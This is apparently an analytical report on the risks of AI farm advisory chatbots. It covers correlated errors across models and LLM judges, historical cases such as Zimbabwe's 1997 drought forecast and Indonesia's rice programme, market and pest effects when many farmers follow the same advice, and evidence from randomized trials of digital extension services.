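| | Errors independent | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Chance that an answer is wrong if both agree on it | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Share of the first chatbot's errors that the second contradicts | 92% | 40% |

Asking the second chatbot still helps, because agreement lowers the chance of error from 8% to about 5%. But a farmer who assumed their errors were independent would expect that chance to be below 1%, and might stop checking.

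Developers face the same problem if they poll several models and use the most common answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is a useful comparison because national law, like farm advice, depends on local rules. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

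Weaker models can add some independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the three best models voting alone were more accurate on that test. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a developer who used one to check a strong adviser would get many false alarms.

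### Forecasting errors and the choice of baseline

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports even higher correlations for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, estimated the chance of 568 events for which people had already made forecasts online. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

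The measure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculates an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0 and is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing and always give a figure close to 50% would both be about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated, even if the small variations in their forecasts were unrelated.

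In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a broader objection to studies of shared errors, including the one by Kim and colleagues. Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to their baseline, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of shared errors.

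Their second experiment shows the opposite danger, that a test can miss real correlation. The researchers had to infer difficulty from the answers, so a question that most models missed counted as hard. If the models are all alike, the questions they all miss will look hard and the correlation will seem to vanish. Jo and colleagues found little correlation when they looked only at OpenAI's models, but more as they added other companies' models. They could not settle whether the models in one of the two main datasets shared more errors than expected, but they concluded that some models in the other did.

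One way around this is to measure difficulty without using the models under test. Kohli measured it by how much 100 people disagreed on each question. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent ones, and difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with smaller models. Adjusting for it hardly changed the correlation among leading models on one dataset and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

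If two chatbots are both wrong about a farmer's cassava, the second opinion hasn't helped her, whether the question was hard or the models learned from the same text. The cause matters more to a developer. If the errors are particular to one supplier's models, switching suppliers may help. If the question is hard for every model, the developer needs local trial data or an agronomist.

### When the judge shares the adviser's mistakes

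Shared errors can also inflate test scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. When this judge model and the model being graded gave the same wrong answer, it counted as correct. The method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judge's answer was wrong.

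Suppose an adviser answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The judge makes the same mistake on 80 of those, and wrongly fails ten correct answers. It passes 790 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so the adviser scores 87% instead of 80%. The 80 errors the judge misses are also the ones that other chatbots are most likely to repeat.

Giving the judge reference answers written by experts reduces this risk, since it doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge. Using several judges may help less than their number suggests. With a correlation of 0.56 between judges, a panel of three, as used in AI AgriBench, would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every combination of judge and adviser against known correct answers.

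### Zimbabwe's drought forecast of 1997

Farm advice had correlated errors long before AI. In 1997 a strong El Niño was developing, and earlier ones had brought drought to southern Africa. Competing forecasts had confused decision-makers before, so in September weather services from 11 countries met in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, to agree on a single forecast.

Their outlook, published online by NOAA (1997), the US ocean and weather agency, was for roughly normal rain across most of the region in October and November, then a trend towards below-normal rain farther south from December to March. The northern limit of the driest area was uncertain, and local conditions could differ. For Zimbabwe's important January-to-March rains, the forecast probabilities were 50% for below normal, 35% for near normal and 15% for above normal, according to an article by the researcher Anthony Patt for the publisher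 Tudor Rose. Each category normally has a one-in-three chance, so the risk of a dry season had risen by half, but there was still an even chance that it wouldn't be dry.

Much of this uncertainty never reached farmers. The media warned of the "mother of all El Niños" and catastrophic crop failure. *Understanding uncertainty* (Patt, 2001) describes how extension officers turned the probabilities into definite statements to avoid confusing people. Many farmers took the forecast to mean there would be no rain at all, according to the Tudor Rose article.

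The official advice was more measured. In October the government's early warning unit encouraged farmers to plant early, choose varieties that ripen quickly and tolerate drought, conserve water, and prepare to sell animals. *ZIMBABWE* (17 November), a crop bulletin from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), records similar advice. Neither account mentions advice to plant less.

Orlove and Tosteson (1999), in *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts Based on El Niño*, estimate that farmers on communal land, who were mostly poor and grew maize to eat, planted 20% to 30% less than average after the El Niño forecast. Their yields also fell by about 40%, partly because they used fewer inputs and had switched to drought-tolerant varieties. Banks lent less because they feared that farmers could not repay, which could hurt even farmers who had not heard the forecast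 or had decided to plant as usual despite it.

Accounts of the rain conflict. Orlove and Tosteson report that the season's rainfall was 70% to 75% of average, but according to Patt's article, the summer rains were near normal. The two may be describing different periods. Orlove and Tosteson describe a wetter than normal January and March and a drier February, which could make January to March near normal overall. December was very dry and almost no rain fell in April, which would lower the season's total. The drought was worse in the south than in the rest of the country.

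Either way, the season doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong, because the forecast gave a 35% chance of near-normal rain. But many people acted on a more certain version of the forecast, all in the same season.

The harm the forecast did is much harder to estimate. FAO's *ZIMBABWE* (11 February 1998) attributes the reduced planting to both late rains and repeated drought warnings. Phillips, Makaudze and Unganai surveyed communal farmers for *Current and potential use of climate forecasts for resource-poor farmers in Zimbabwe* (2001) and found that most did not act on the expectation of a dry season. Almost all had their own ways of predicting the weather, which generally agreed with the official forecast that year, so some would probably have planted less even without the official forecast.

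Many farmers nevertheless blamed their poor harvests on bad advice. They believed they would have done better if officials had told them to stagger their planting dates, which would have spread the risk across each farm. A leader of the smallholders' union said that the forecasts had caused "overwhelming panic". Large commercial farmers, who had more sources of information and more ways to respond, planted early, stored fodder and had fairly minor losses.

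Several forecasts aren't always safer than one. Zimbabwe's farmers heard about the drought from newspapers, radio, extension officers and banks, and may have taken these as separate confirmations, though much of the information came from the same source. A rival forecast might have reminded them that the outcome was uncertain. But Orlove and Tosteson think that competition between forecasting agencies in Peru did more harm than good, and may have led the president to stop listening to any of them. A single forecast would avoid both problems if farmers were told its probabilities.

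### Whether older forms of advice are safer

Radio programmes and official manuals also give everyone the same advice, such as Kenya's unprofitable fertilizer package. An evaluator should therefore compare how correlated farmers' errors are under the AI adviser with how correlated they are under the advice farmers get now. A chatbot that draws on a national manual may add little correlation if farmers mostly follow that manual already. But if they now ask many different dealers and neighbours, moving them all to one chatbot could make their errors much more correlated, even if the chatbot made fewer mistakes.

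A shared error can also be easier to correct. If a chatbot gets a wrong dose from one faulty page, staff can remove the page in an afternoon and use the service's records to warn the farmers who received the wrong dose. When 500 extension agents each misremember a different dose, someone has to find and retrain each of them.

That advantage depends on someone noticing the error. Suppose a fault makes 40% of answers about one crop wrong. An agronomist who reads ten of those answers at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad one (1 − 0.6¹⁰). But if the fault affects only one question in 10,000 and she reads 100 answers a day from the whole service, she will need about 100 days on average to find it. By then, a service that answered 48,000 questions a day, roughly the average for Bharat-VISTAAR in its first months, would have repeated the error about 480 times.

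Mistakes in radio advice are easier to catch than a chatbot's because anyone can listen. An agronomist who hears a dangerous dose on the morning programme can phone the station. A chatbot can give the same dose in thousands of private conversations, each worded differently, and farmers who lose their crops may blame the weather rather than the advice. Corrections can also come too late, since removing a faulty planting date doesn't help farmers who have already sown.

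### How to test for shared errors

Published tests of farm advisers have focused on average scores, which don't show whether errors are scattered or shared by many farmers. Evaluators could look for shared errors in several ways without involving farmers.

When an adviser gives a wrong answer, the evaluator can reword the question and ask it in other dialects and languages. If most versions get the right answer, the error probably reaches only some of the farmers who ask, but if every version gets the same wrong answer, it will probably reach nearly all of them. Consistent answers can still be wrong. In a test of business reasoning, *FirmCORe* (2026) found that models gave the same wrong answer in two languages on 21.5% to 38.8% of question pairs.

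Rewording a question helps diagnose a known error, but it is a poor way to enlarge a test. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to 20 raised this effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. The effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings, however many times the evaluator asks.

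The same approach can show whether a rival service would catch the error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to compare two models by asking each one every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question. The evaluator leaves out the pairs in which both answers are right and calculates the share of the remaining pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose one adviser gives a particular wrong dose four times out of five, the other gives that same dose three times, and their remaining answers are right. The advisers share the error in 12 of the 25 pairs and are both right in two, so the result is 12 out of 23, or 52%.

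An evaluator could test for correlated errors by simulating 2,000 farmers, 100 in each of 20 districts, with crops, languages and questions taken from real records. Suppose agronomists find 40 harmful answers. If the errors are scattered, most districts will have between zero and five. If all 40 are in one district, two in five farmers there could be harmed, although the overall error rate is still 2%. Even eight in one district would be a warning, because scattered errors would produce a cluster that large in only about 2% of such tests. The evaluator should also group the errors by crop, language and source document.

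This shows which farmers share an error, but not how the number of errors varies from season to season. To measure that variation, the evaluator has to change something the farmers have in common. She can test the adviser on the same 2,000 farmers using forecasts from 20 past years, or compare its old and new versions on those farmers before an update. The two versions might each make 40 harmful errors, but the old version's errors might be scattered while the new version's all involve one crop.

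Simulated farmers have no money to lose, so they can't show how many real farmers would follow the advice. If a language model writes the simulated farmers' questions, it may make the same errors as the adviser, so questions recorded from real farmers are safer.

**The evaluator can plant an error in a source document.** In a private copy of the service, she multiplies one pesticide dose in one manual by ten, then repeats the simulation. If 60 of the 2,000 simulated farmers ask about that treatment and 45 get the wrong dose, the same error in the live service would reach about 2,250 of every 100,000 farmers. She can also check whether the safety rules block any of the answers and whether the adviser detects that another manual gives a different dose.

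The test should include the staff who monitor the service, without telling them which document is wrong. Suppose the error would reach 50 farmers a day. If the staff took 12 days to find it and two more to remove it, 700 farmers would receive the wrong dose. Finding it in two days would reduce that to 200. After the staff correct the manual, the evaluator should ask the questions again, because a service that stores approved answers for reuse may keep giving out the wrong dose.

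## Effects on prices, supplies and pests when many farmers act alike

Advice that is right for any one farmer can also lose farmers money when thousands follow it. They may all sell the same crop into one market, compete for scarce fertilizer, or expose the same insects to the same chemical. An agronomist who grades answers one at a time will miss this problem.

### When everyone plants the high-priced crop

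Suppose 200 farmers in a district sell onions in the local market. Each spends $150 to grow one tonne and sells it for $300, a profit of $150. Their neighbours make $100 from maize on similar plots. A chatbot that compares these profits will tell a maize grower to switch. If she is the only one who does, she gains about $49.

If many switch, the result depends on how buyers respond to a larger supply. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. These farms are invented, but the example uses an elasticity of −1.1, which Burke, Bergquist and Miguel (2019), in *Sell Low and Buy High*, take from experiments in western Kenya and apply to maize. The price is then:

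*price = $300 × (tonnes sold ÷ 200)^(−1/1.1)*

| Farmers who switch | Tonnes sold | Price per tonne | Profit from onions | Compared with maize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | $299 | $149 | +$49 |
| 20 | 220 | $275 | $125 | +$25 |
| 44 | 244 | $250 | $100 | $0 |
| 100 | 300 | $208 | $58 | −$42 |

If 100 farmers switch, each is worse off than if she had stayed with maize. The 200 established growers lose more, about $92 each, although they may never have used the chatbot. Most of this money goes to people who buy onions, so the district loses much less than its onion growers do. If demand were less responsive, with an elasticity of −0.5, the price would fall to $133, below the cost of growing the crop.

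Traders can limit the fall in price by trucking onions to places where they are scarce. If transport cost nothing, the local price would hardly change. But a national service may be recommending onions in those places too.

The chatbot wrongly used the current price as its forecast of the harvest price. If it makes the same mistake next season, when onions are cheap, it will recommend another crop, and the growers who switch will push the onion price back up. Farmers followed this pattern long before chatbots existed, but a shared adviser could make the price swings larger by getting more farmers to switch at the same time.

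### Shortages of seed and chemicals

Dealers order stock months ahead, so a sudden recommendation to many farmers can cause a shortage. Suppose a district's dealers hold 1,000 bags of a fertilizer that costs $25 and adds $45 to the value of a typical harvest. Normally 400 farmers buy a bag each. An adviser then persuades another 2,000 to try it. If dealers raise the price to $42, the farmers who buy a bag gain $3 instead of $20, and 1,400 others go without. The regular customers either pay $17 more or miss out. If dealers keep the price at $25, farmers who live near a shop get the fertilizer, and the rest waste a journey and perhaps some of the planting season.

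Demand can jump this much. In the Tanzanian trial described earlier, soil-test advice made voucher holders about 12 times as likely to use ammonium sulfate. If a whole district responded that way, its dealers would soon run out of it.

Shortages are easier to fix than pest problems, since dealers can order more for the next season. A developer can also prevent many shortages by telling suppliers what the adviser is about to recommend, or by having it name a second product that would work nearly as well.

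### Price information in Uganda and Ghana

Some advice affects markets without changing what anyone plants. Governments and companies have long sent market prices to farmers by radio or text message to help them judge whether a trader's offer is fair. Early studies in Uganda and Peru found that these services raised the prices farmers received by 13% to 15%.

In a non-experimental study, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2012) examined the Ugandan radio service's effect on the market as a whole. *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and “Bargaining Spillovers”* (Hildebrandt, Nyarko and colleagues, 2015) summarizes their findings. Informed farmers changed how they sold their crops, prices in the towns fell, and traders then paid less at the farm gate. Farmers without the information were worse off, and the average effect on revenue across all farmers was minimal.

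The early results and the later one can both be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose every farmer gets 100 for a bag of maize before the broadcasts, and afterwards informed farmers get 105 and the others get 92. A researcher who compares the two groups will report a gain of 13, but informed farmers gained only 5. If half of all farmers are informed, the average price has fallen to 98.5.

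Hildebrandt and colleagues found the opposite effect in Ghana. They followed about 1,000 farmers in 100 communities from 2011 to 2013. Half of the groups of communities, chosen by lottery, got weekly text messages with prices in local and city markets. The messages raised the price farmers got for yams by 8% to 9%. By the second year, farmers who got no messages but had close links to villages that did were also getting about 10% more.

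The researchers think that because yam traders bargain with each farmer and can't tell who knows the city price, they began making better offers to anyone likely to know it. Farmers who got no messages but lived in well-connected villages benefited without learning the prices. Prices for other crops, which involve less bargaining, didn't change.

If the researchers had simply compared farmers who received messages with farmers who didn't, they would have concluded that the service had no lasting benefit. Ignoring the effect on other farmers can therefore make a service look better than it is, as in Uganda, or worse, as in Ghana. Hildebrandt and colleagues think the results differ because the Ugandan service was much larger and the markets worked differently.

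### Varying the share of farmers treated

The usual analysis of a randomized trial assumes that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. Munro, Kuang and Wager (2021) explain that this assumption fails when a programme changes market prices. A trial with a few farmers in each market will miss the change because so few farmers hardly move the price, as the first row of the onion table shows. Any change in price also reaches everyone who sells the crop there, including the comparison group, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes most of the price effect.

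Burke and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the share of farmers treated. They worked with One Acre Fund, a charity that supplies Kenyan farmers with seed and fertilizer on credit. Many maize growers in the area sold at harvest to pay school fees, then bought maize back months later, when it typically cost at least 40% more. The charity offered some of them a loan at harvest so that they could store their maize instead of selling it right away.

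The researchers randomly assigned nine areas to be "high intensity" and eight to be "low intensity". They enrolled 80% of the charity's farmer groups in the high-intensity areas and 40% in the low-intensity areas. Within every area, they then randomly chose which groups to offer the loan. As a result, about 14% of all farmers in the high-intensity areas got an offer, compared with 7% in the low-intensity areas. The trial began with 1,589 farmers and ran for two seasons, during which staff recorded maize prices every month at 52 markets.

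Farmers who were offered a loan stored about 25% more maize and earned about $18 more over the year, after interest. In the high-intensity areas, so many farmers held back their maize that prices just after harvest were almost 4% higher than in the low-intensity areas. Late in the season, prices in the high-intensity areas were almost 2% lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

A rough calculation suggests the size of the early price rise is plausible. Just after harvest, farmers with loan offers held 48.6% more maize than the comparison group. Since 7% more of the population had offers in the high-intensity areas, about 3.4% less maize reached the market (0.07 × 48.6%). Dividing this by the elasticity of 1.1 gives a price rise of about 3.1%. The measured rise at that point was about 2.5%.

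Because prices rose less after harvest, storing maize earned farmers less. The loans clearly raised revenue in the low-intensity areas, but in the high-intensity areas the researchers couldn't distinguish the gain from zero. If they had run the trial only in high-intensity areas, they might have concluded that the loans didn't work.

That would probably have been wrong, because farmers without loans seem to have benefited from steadier prices. Burke and colleagues estimate that these farmers received 81% of the total gain in the high-intensity areas. The estimate is very uncertain, and they calculate that confirming the effect on farmers without loans would take a sample more than 32 times as large as theirs.

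The trial tested loans. Advice alone might do less, since a farmer who needs cash for school fees can't wait for a better price. But if an adviser persuaded farmers to store their maize, the effect on the market should be similar.

An evaluator could test an adviser with the same design. In this invented example, the figures are average profits per farmer:

| | Areas with few users | Areas with many users |
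|---|---|---|
| Users | $148 | $96 |
| Non-users | $100 | $90 |

In areas with few users, the adviser seems to be worth $48. In areas with many users, a comparison between neighbours still shows a gain of $6. But compared with non-users in the areas with few users, users in these areas earn $4 less and non-users earn $10 less. Everyone is worse off when the adviser is widely used, and only a comparison between areas reveals this. The evaluator should include some areas with no users, because even a few users may affect prices slightly.

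The areas have to be far enough apart to have separate markets, and the number of areas limits what the trial can detect, however many farmers live in each. Once a service covers a whole country, no unaffected markets remain for comparison, so researchers have to estimate the effect with a model of how farmers produce, consume and trade. *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions* does this for a subsidy on modern farm inputs in Uganda, using results from smaller trials to set the model's parameters. It finds that the average benefit and who receives it change when the subsidy reaches everyone.

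### How pests adapt to a common practice

Prices can recover within a season or two, but a pest that becomes resistant to a chemical may stay resistant for years. Suppose one insect in 10,000 can survive a new insecticide, which kills 90% of the others. If every farmer sprays, the ratio of resistant to ordinary insects rises tenfold each generation, so after four generations half the insects are resistant.

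If only half the fields are sprayed and the insects move freely between them, 55% of ordinary insects survive each generation. The ratio of resistant to ordinary insects then rises by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8, per generation, and resistant insects take about 15 generations to reach half the population. Real insects are more complicated, but a chemical still stops working sooner for all farmers when more of them use it.

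Spraying can also increase a pest's numbers by killing the insects and spiders that eat it. Entomologists call this resurgence. A standard example is the brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect. A female lays 200 to 400 eggs inside the leaf sheaths of rice plants, where sprays don't reach them, and a generation takes 22 days. Suppose she lays 300 eggs, half of them female. If predators leave two survivors, the population stays level. If spraying has killed the predators and 20 survive, the population grows tenfold each generation, or a thousandfold in 66 days.

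### Rice in Indonesia

Indonesia's rice programme shows what can happen when millions of farmers get the same recommendation. The main source here is Thorburn (2015), *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia*. The government began the programme, BIMAS or "Mass Guidance", in the 1960s to end dependence on imported rice. It offered farmers credit, high-yielding seed, fertilizer and insecticide. By 1984 some 14,000 field agents were visiting selected farmers every two weeks, and those farmers passed the instructions on to others.

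Farmers had little choice but to follow the advice. Those who bought seed on credit had to take the whole package, including insecticides to spray on fixed dates whether or not they had seen pests. In some places officials cut down the crops of farmers who planted older varieties. The government's spending on pesticide subsidies rose from $50 million a year in the 1970s to more than $150 million a year in the mid-1980s.

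The programme succeeded in raising output. Average yields rose from 2 to 4.5 tonnes per hectare, and Indonesia, once the world's largest rice importer, grew enough rice for itself in 1984.

But the new varieties were closely related, and most farmers were spraying. The brown planthopper, previously a minor insect, was destroying crops by the mid-1970s. Plant breeders responded with varieties it avoided, which farmers adopted quickly in 1975 and 1976. By 1977 a new type of planthopper was feeding on them. Another set of varieties resisted the insect until 1985, then failed suddenly. In two seasons planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice.

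The government was slow to learn how bad the damage was. Local officials didn't want to embarrass their superiors, so the reported losses shrank at each level on the way to the capital. According to a story popular among supporters of the later reforms, the truth came out only when farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother.

Scientists brought matchboxes of insects and spiders to Suharto's office to explain the problem, and in late 1986 he banned 57 products containing 28 broad-spectrum pesticides. Ten brands thought to control planthoppers with less damage to other insects remained legal. He also began phasing out the subsidies and made integrated pest management national policy. Under this approach, farmers protect the pest's natural enemies and spray only when they need to.

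The first attempt to teach it, through the old system of agents and instructions, spent its budget in seven months and reached fewer than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers it was meant to train. From 1989 a new programme ran "farmer field schools", in which about 25 farmers met weekly for a season to examine the insects in a rice field and decide what to do. Participants cut their spraying from an average of 2.8 times a season to less than once, and had slightly higher yields. By 1999 more than a million farmers had attended, and the planthopper was no longer a serious problem.

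Then the funding ended and the government relaxed its controls on pesticide sales. Between 2000 and 2012, pesticide imports rose from $50 million to almost $300 million. Severe planthopper outbreaks returned from 2009, and Thorburn reports losses close to or above those of 1985 and 1986. *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic pesticides*, a review of alternatives to insecticides, describes the same sequence across tropical Asia, where outbreaks eased when farmers sprayed less in the 1980s and 1990s, then returned with heavier spraying and resistant insects.

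The timing and the known biology of planthoppers are both consistent with spraying having caused the outbreaks. They don't prove it, because seed, fertilizer, irrigation and spraying all changed together. Thorburn also warns that official figures on crop losses are poor, and his account of the recent outbreaks relies on interviews, his own observations and small surveys.

The insecticide advice was probably wrong even for a farmer acting alone, since research has found no clear link between heavier spraying and higher rice yields. The resistant seed is a better example of good advice that failed because so many farmers followed it. The seed protected their crops at first, but planting it so widely let planthoppers that could feed on it spread quickly.

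Fewer farmers would follow a chatbot's advice than followed the old programme, because a chatbot can't cut down their crops. But a government that linked a national adviser to its subsidies or farm loans could come closer to the old programme's coercion than it intended.

### Spreading crops and coordinating dates

An adviser with many users can count how many farmers it advises to plant each crop, which no dealer or neighbour can do. In the onion example, suppose 250 maize growers ask what to plant and 40% follow the advice. If the chatbot recommends onions to all of them, 100 switch and lose money. If it recommends onions to only 50, about 20 switch and gain $25 each. The established growers still lose $25 each, so this limit protects the chatbot's users better than it protects other farmers.

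It may also be unfair, since the chatbot would be withholding a profitable idea from 200 people. Farmers who compared answers might reasonably stop trusting it. The alternative is to tell everyone how many farmers plan to grow onions and what the price is likely to be at different totals, then let each decide. The forecast would need updating as plans changed.

Sometimes the best way to control a pest is for all farmers to do the same thing. In 1990 the white stem borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into rice stems, was damaging crops in the Indonesian district of Indramayu. Thorburn describes how farmers there worked out that the moths emerge after the first heavy rain of the season and die within about a week if they find no young rice to lay their eggs on. The farmers persuaded surrounding villages to delay sowing their seedbeds until the moths had died. Damage fell below 5%, compared with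 25% in neighbouring areas. If a few villages had sown early, the moths would have survived and threatened the other villages' crops too.

Farmers who plant at the same time also harvest at the same time, which lowers the price. But varying the sowing date may feed a pest, so a developer can't simply program an adviser to vary its recommendations as much as possible. Varying the crop or the type of insecticide may help.

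Before release, evaluators can check whether an adviser gives the same advice to dangerously many farmers by adding up its recommendations to simulated farmers. Suppose it tells 300 of 2,000 simulated farmers to switch to onions. If it had 100,000 real users and 40% of those told to switch did so, 6,000 farmers would start growing onions. If the region already has 10,000 onion growers and all the plots are similar in size, supply would rise by 60%. With a price elasticity of demand of −1.1, the price would fall by about 35%.

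## What randomized field trials show and what harm they can detect

Tests with simulated farmers show what an adviser recommends, but not who follows the advice or what happens to their crops. To learn that, researchers can run a randomized trial, in which they choose by lot who gets the service and compare those farmers with the rest. The two groups should be alike in other ways, so a clear difference between them is probably due to the service. Farmers without the service still ask dealers and neighbours, so the trial compares the service with baseline advice. In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers assign whole villages by lot, because farmers might otherwise pass the advice on to neighbours in the comparison group.

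Most completed trials tested older services, for which people wrote or recorded the advice. These trials are still useful for judging AI advisers because they show how many farmers act on digital advice and how hard it is to measure the effect on harvests and incomes.

### Text messages and recorded calls

*Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combines six text-message trials that covered 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda between 2015 and 2019. All six programmes told farmers about lime for acid soils, and four also recommended particular fertilizers. To measure purchases without relying on farmers' own reports, the researchers either counted orders placed with One Acre Fund or gave the treatment and control groups discount coupons and tracked which ones farmers used in local shops.

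The messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 10 farmers in 100 would have bought lime without the messages, the odds are 10 to 90, and multiplying them by 1.22 raises the number of buyers to about 12 in 100. The researchers also measured the change directly and found an increase of about 2 percentage points.

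By the formula used earlier to compare error rates, a trial needs about 3,800 farmers in each group to reliably detect an effect this small, such as a rise from 10% to 12%. The smallest of the six trials had about 800 altogether. Its odds ratio for lime was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.42, so the messages might have nearly halved the odds of using lime or raised them by about 40%. This result is compatible with the same modest benefit as the others, though someone who read only that trial could easily conclude that text messages don't work.

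Fabregas and colleagues had no data on yields, so they couldn't tell whether farmers gained or lost. They estimate that a large programme would bring farmers $46 for every dollar spent, but the estimate relies on yields from agronomic experiments, which can overstate what farmers gain on their own.

Any losses were probably small. In the areas where the programmes recommended lime, only 68% of soil tests fell below the usual pH threshold for acidity that harms maize, so the advice may have been wrong for some farmers. But lime is cheap, and farmers who got the messages spent less than a dollar more on it than the comparison group. Two of the programmes also told farmers to try lime on a small area first. The same error rate would be much more serious in advice to spend $100 on fertilizer.

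Farmers can also change what they buy without any visible gain. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*, studied a phone service for cotton growers in Gujarat, India. The trial had 1,200 farmers in 40 villages, according to *Mobile Phone-Based Extension Services and Agricultural Advice for Cotton Farmers in Gujarat*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Cole and Fernando's 2016 draft reported that the advice raised cumin yields by 28%, and cotton yields by 8.6% among farmers who also got reminders. In the version accepted for publication, farmers still consistently adopted the recommended cotton inputs, but the researchers found no systematic evidence of higher yields or profits.

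Yields vary so much that estimates of gains or losses can be unreliable. The final result also does not show whether some farmers spent more on inputs and got nothing back.

Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring harm in *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, a trial of Ama Krushi, a free phone service in the eastern Indian state of Odisha. The service sends farmers recorded advice every week and lets them record questions, which local agronomists answer within a few days. They recruited 13,675 rice farmers, offered the service to a randomly chosen half, and surveyed an early group of about 5,200 over two seasons. Farmers with the service reported harvests about 4% larger than those without it.

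In the second year, the researchers also asked farmers whether they had lost more than half of their rice. Farmers with the service were 21% less likely to report such a loss in areas that had too little rain, but the service made almost no difference in areas hit by sudden river floods.

These results have some weaknesses. Farmers reported the losses themselves, and satellite estimates of yields showed a gain in the first year but none in the second. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, which developed the service, and a third sits on its board. But the trial shows that researchers can count severe losses directly, whereas measuring the effect on profits precisely would have taken a survey about ten times as large.

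### Forecasts that changed farmers' plans

J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes a trial in which Burlig, Jina and colleagues tested a long-range monsoon forecast in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. In early May, households in 100 villages received a forecast that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June. Another 100 villages got no forecast, and households in the remaining 50 got insurance instead.

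The researchers first asked each farmer when she expected the rains. The forecast was for an average year, so it was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. Farmers who got bad news cut the land they planted by 22%, and those who got good news increased it by 21%. If the two groups were the same size, the average change would be close to zero, even though both groups changed how much they planted.

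Among farmers whose forecast was bad news, farm profits were about $341 lower than in the comparison group, though the estimate is imprecise. Lower profits don't necessarily mean the forecast harmed these farmers, because they had deliberately planted less, and more of them seem to have run a business outside farming. Food consumption rose by 7% on average among all farmers who got the forecast, but this average doesn't show whether those who planted less ended up better off.

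The forecast was also very accurate that year. In tests against the previous 50 years, it was right about 73% of the time, so farmers can expect it to be wrong about one year in four. The trial measured what farmers gain when the forecast is right, and the effect could be very different in a year when it is wrong, particularly for those who planted more because of it.

In a trial in the western state of Maharashtra, Fafchamps and Minten (2012) gave farmers weather forecasts, market prices and crop advice by text message and found no effect on farming practices, crop losses or sales. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) lists this trial as the exception among six randomized trials of forecasts. The report suggests that farmers may have overlooked the forecasts because they received up to 100 messages a month.

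That isn't evidence that the advice was safe, since farmers don't seem to have acted on it. The same messages might do harm in a service that farmers paid more attention to.

### What farmers say they did

Digital Green's uptake figure, 70% of farmers within 30 days, matches what 450 FarmerChat users in Kenya said in a phone survey, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). It is far higher than the 2 percentage points in the text-message trials. The survey also included an unusual check on farmers' answers.

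Digital Green supplied the last three questions each user had asked FarmerChat, along with its answers. Interviewers could see the questions but not the answers. They asked farmers whether they remembered a question and what they had done as a result. Analysts then compared each farmer's account with the advice she had received.

About two-thirds of the farmers named an action they had taken. The action matched the advice at least partly for 49% of all those surveyed, but completely for only about 24%. One farmer had bought pesticides after FarmerChat suggested rearing black soldier flies.

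The estimated harm depends heavily on which of these figures an evaluator uses. In the earlier example, an adviser gave harmful answers to 2,000 of 100,000 farmers, and each farmer who followed one lost $60. The expected loss is $84,000 at 70% uptake, $58,800 at 49%, and $28,800 at 24%. The lowest figure may not be the right one, because following only part of an answer can cause harm. For example, a farmer who buys the recommended pesticide but ignores the safety instructions would count as a partial match.

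A randomized trial can measure how much an adviser changes what farmers do, which a survey of users alone can't do even if it records their behaviour perfectly. Suppose 70% of users spread fertilizer at the recommended time, but 60% of similar farmers without the adviser do too. The adviser has then changed the behaviour of only 10% of its users.

FarmerChat's users had also asked for help, whereas the text messages were unsolicited and promoted only a few products. A chatbot's true effect on behaviour is therefore probably more than 2 percentage points but well below 70. The surveyed users were also better educated than most smallholders, and about half had a university, polytechnic or higher qualification.

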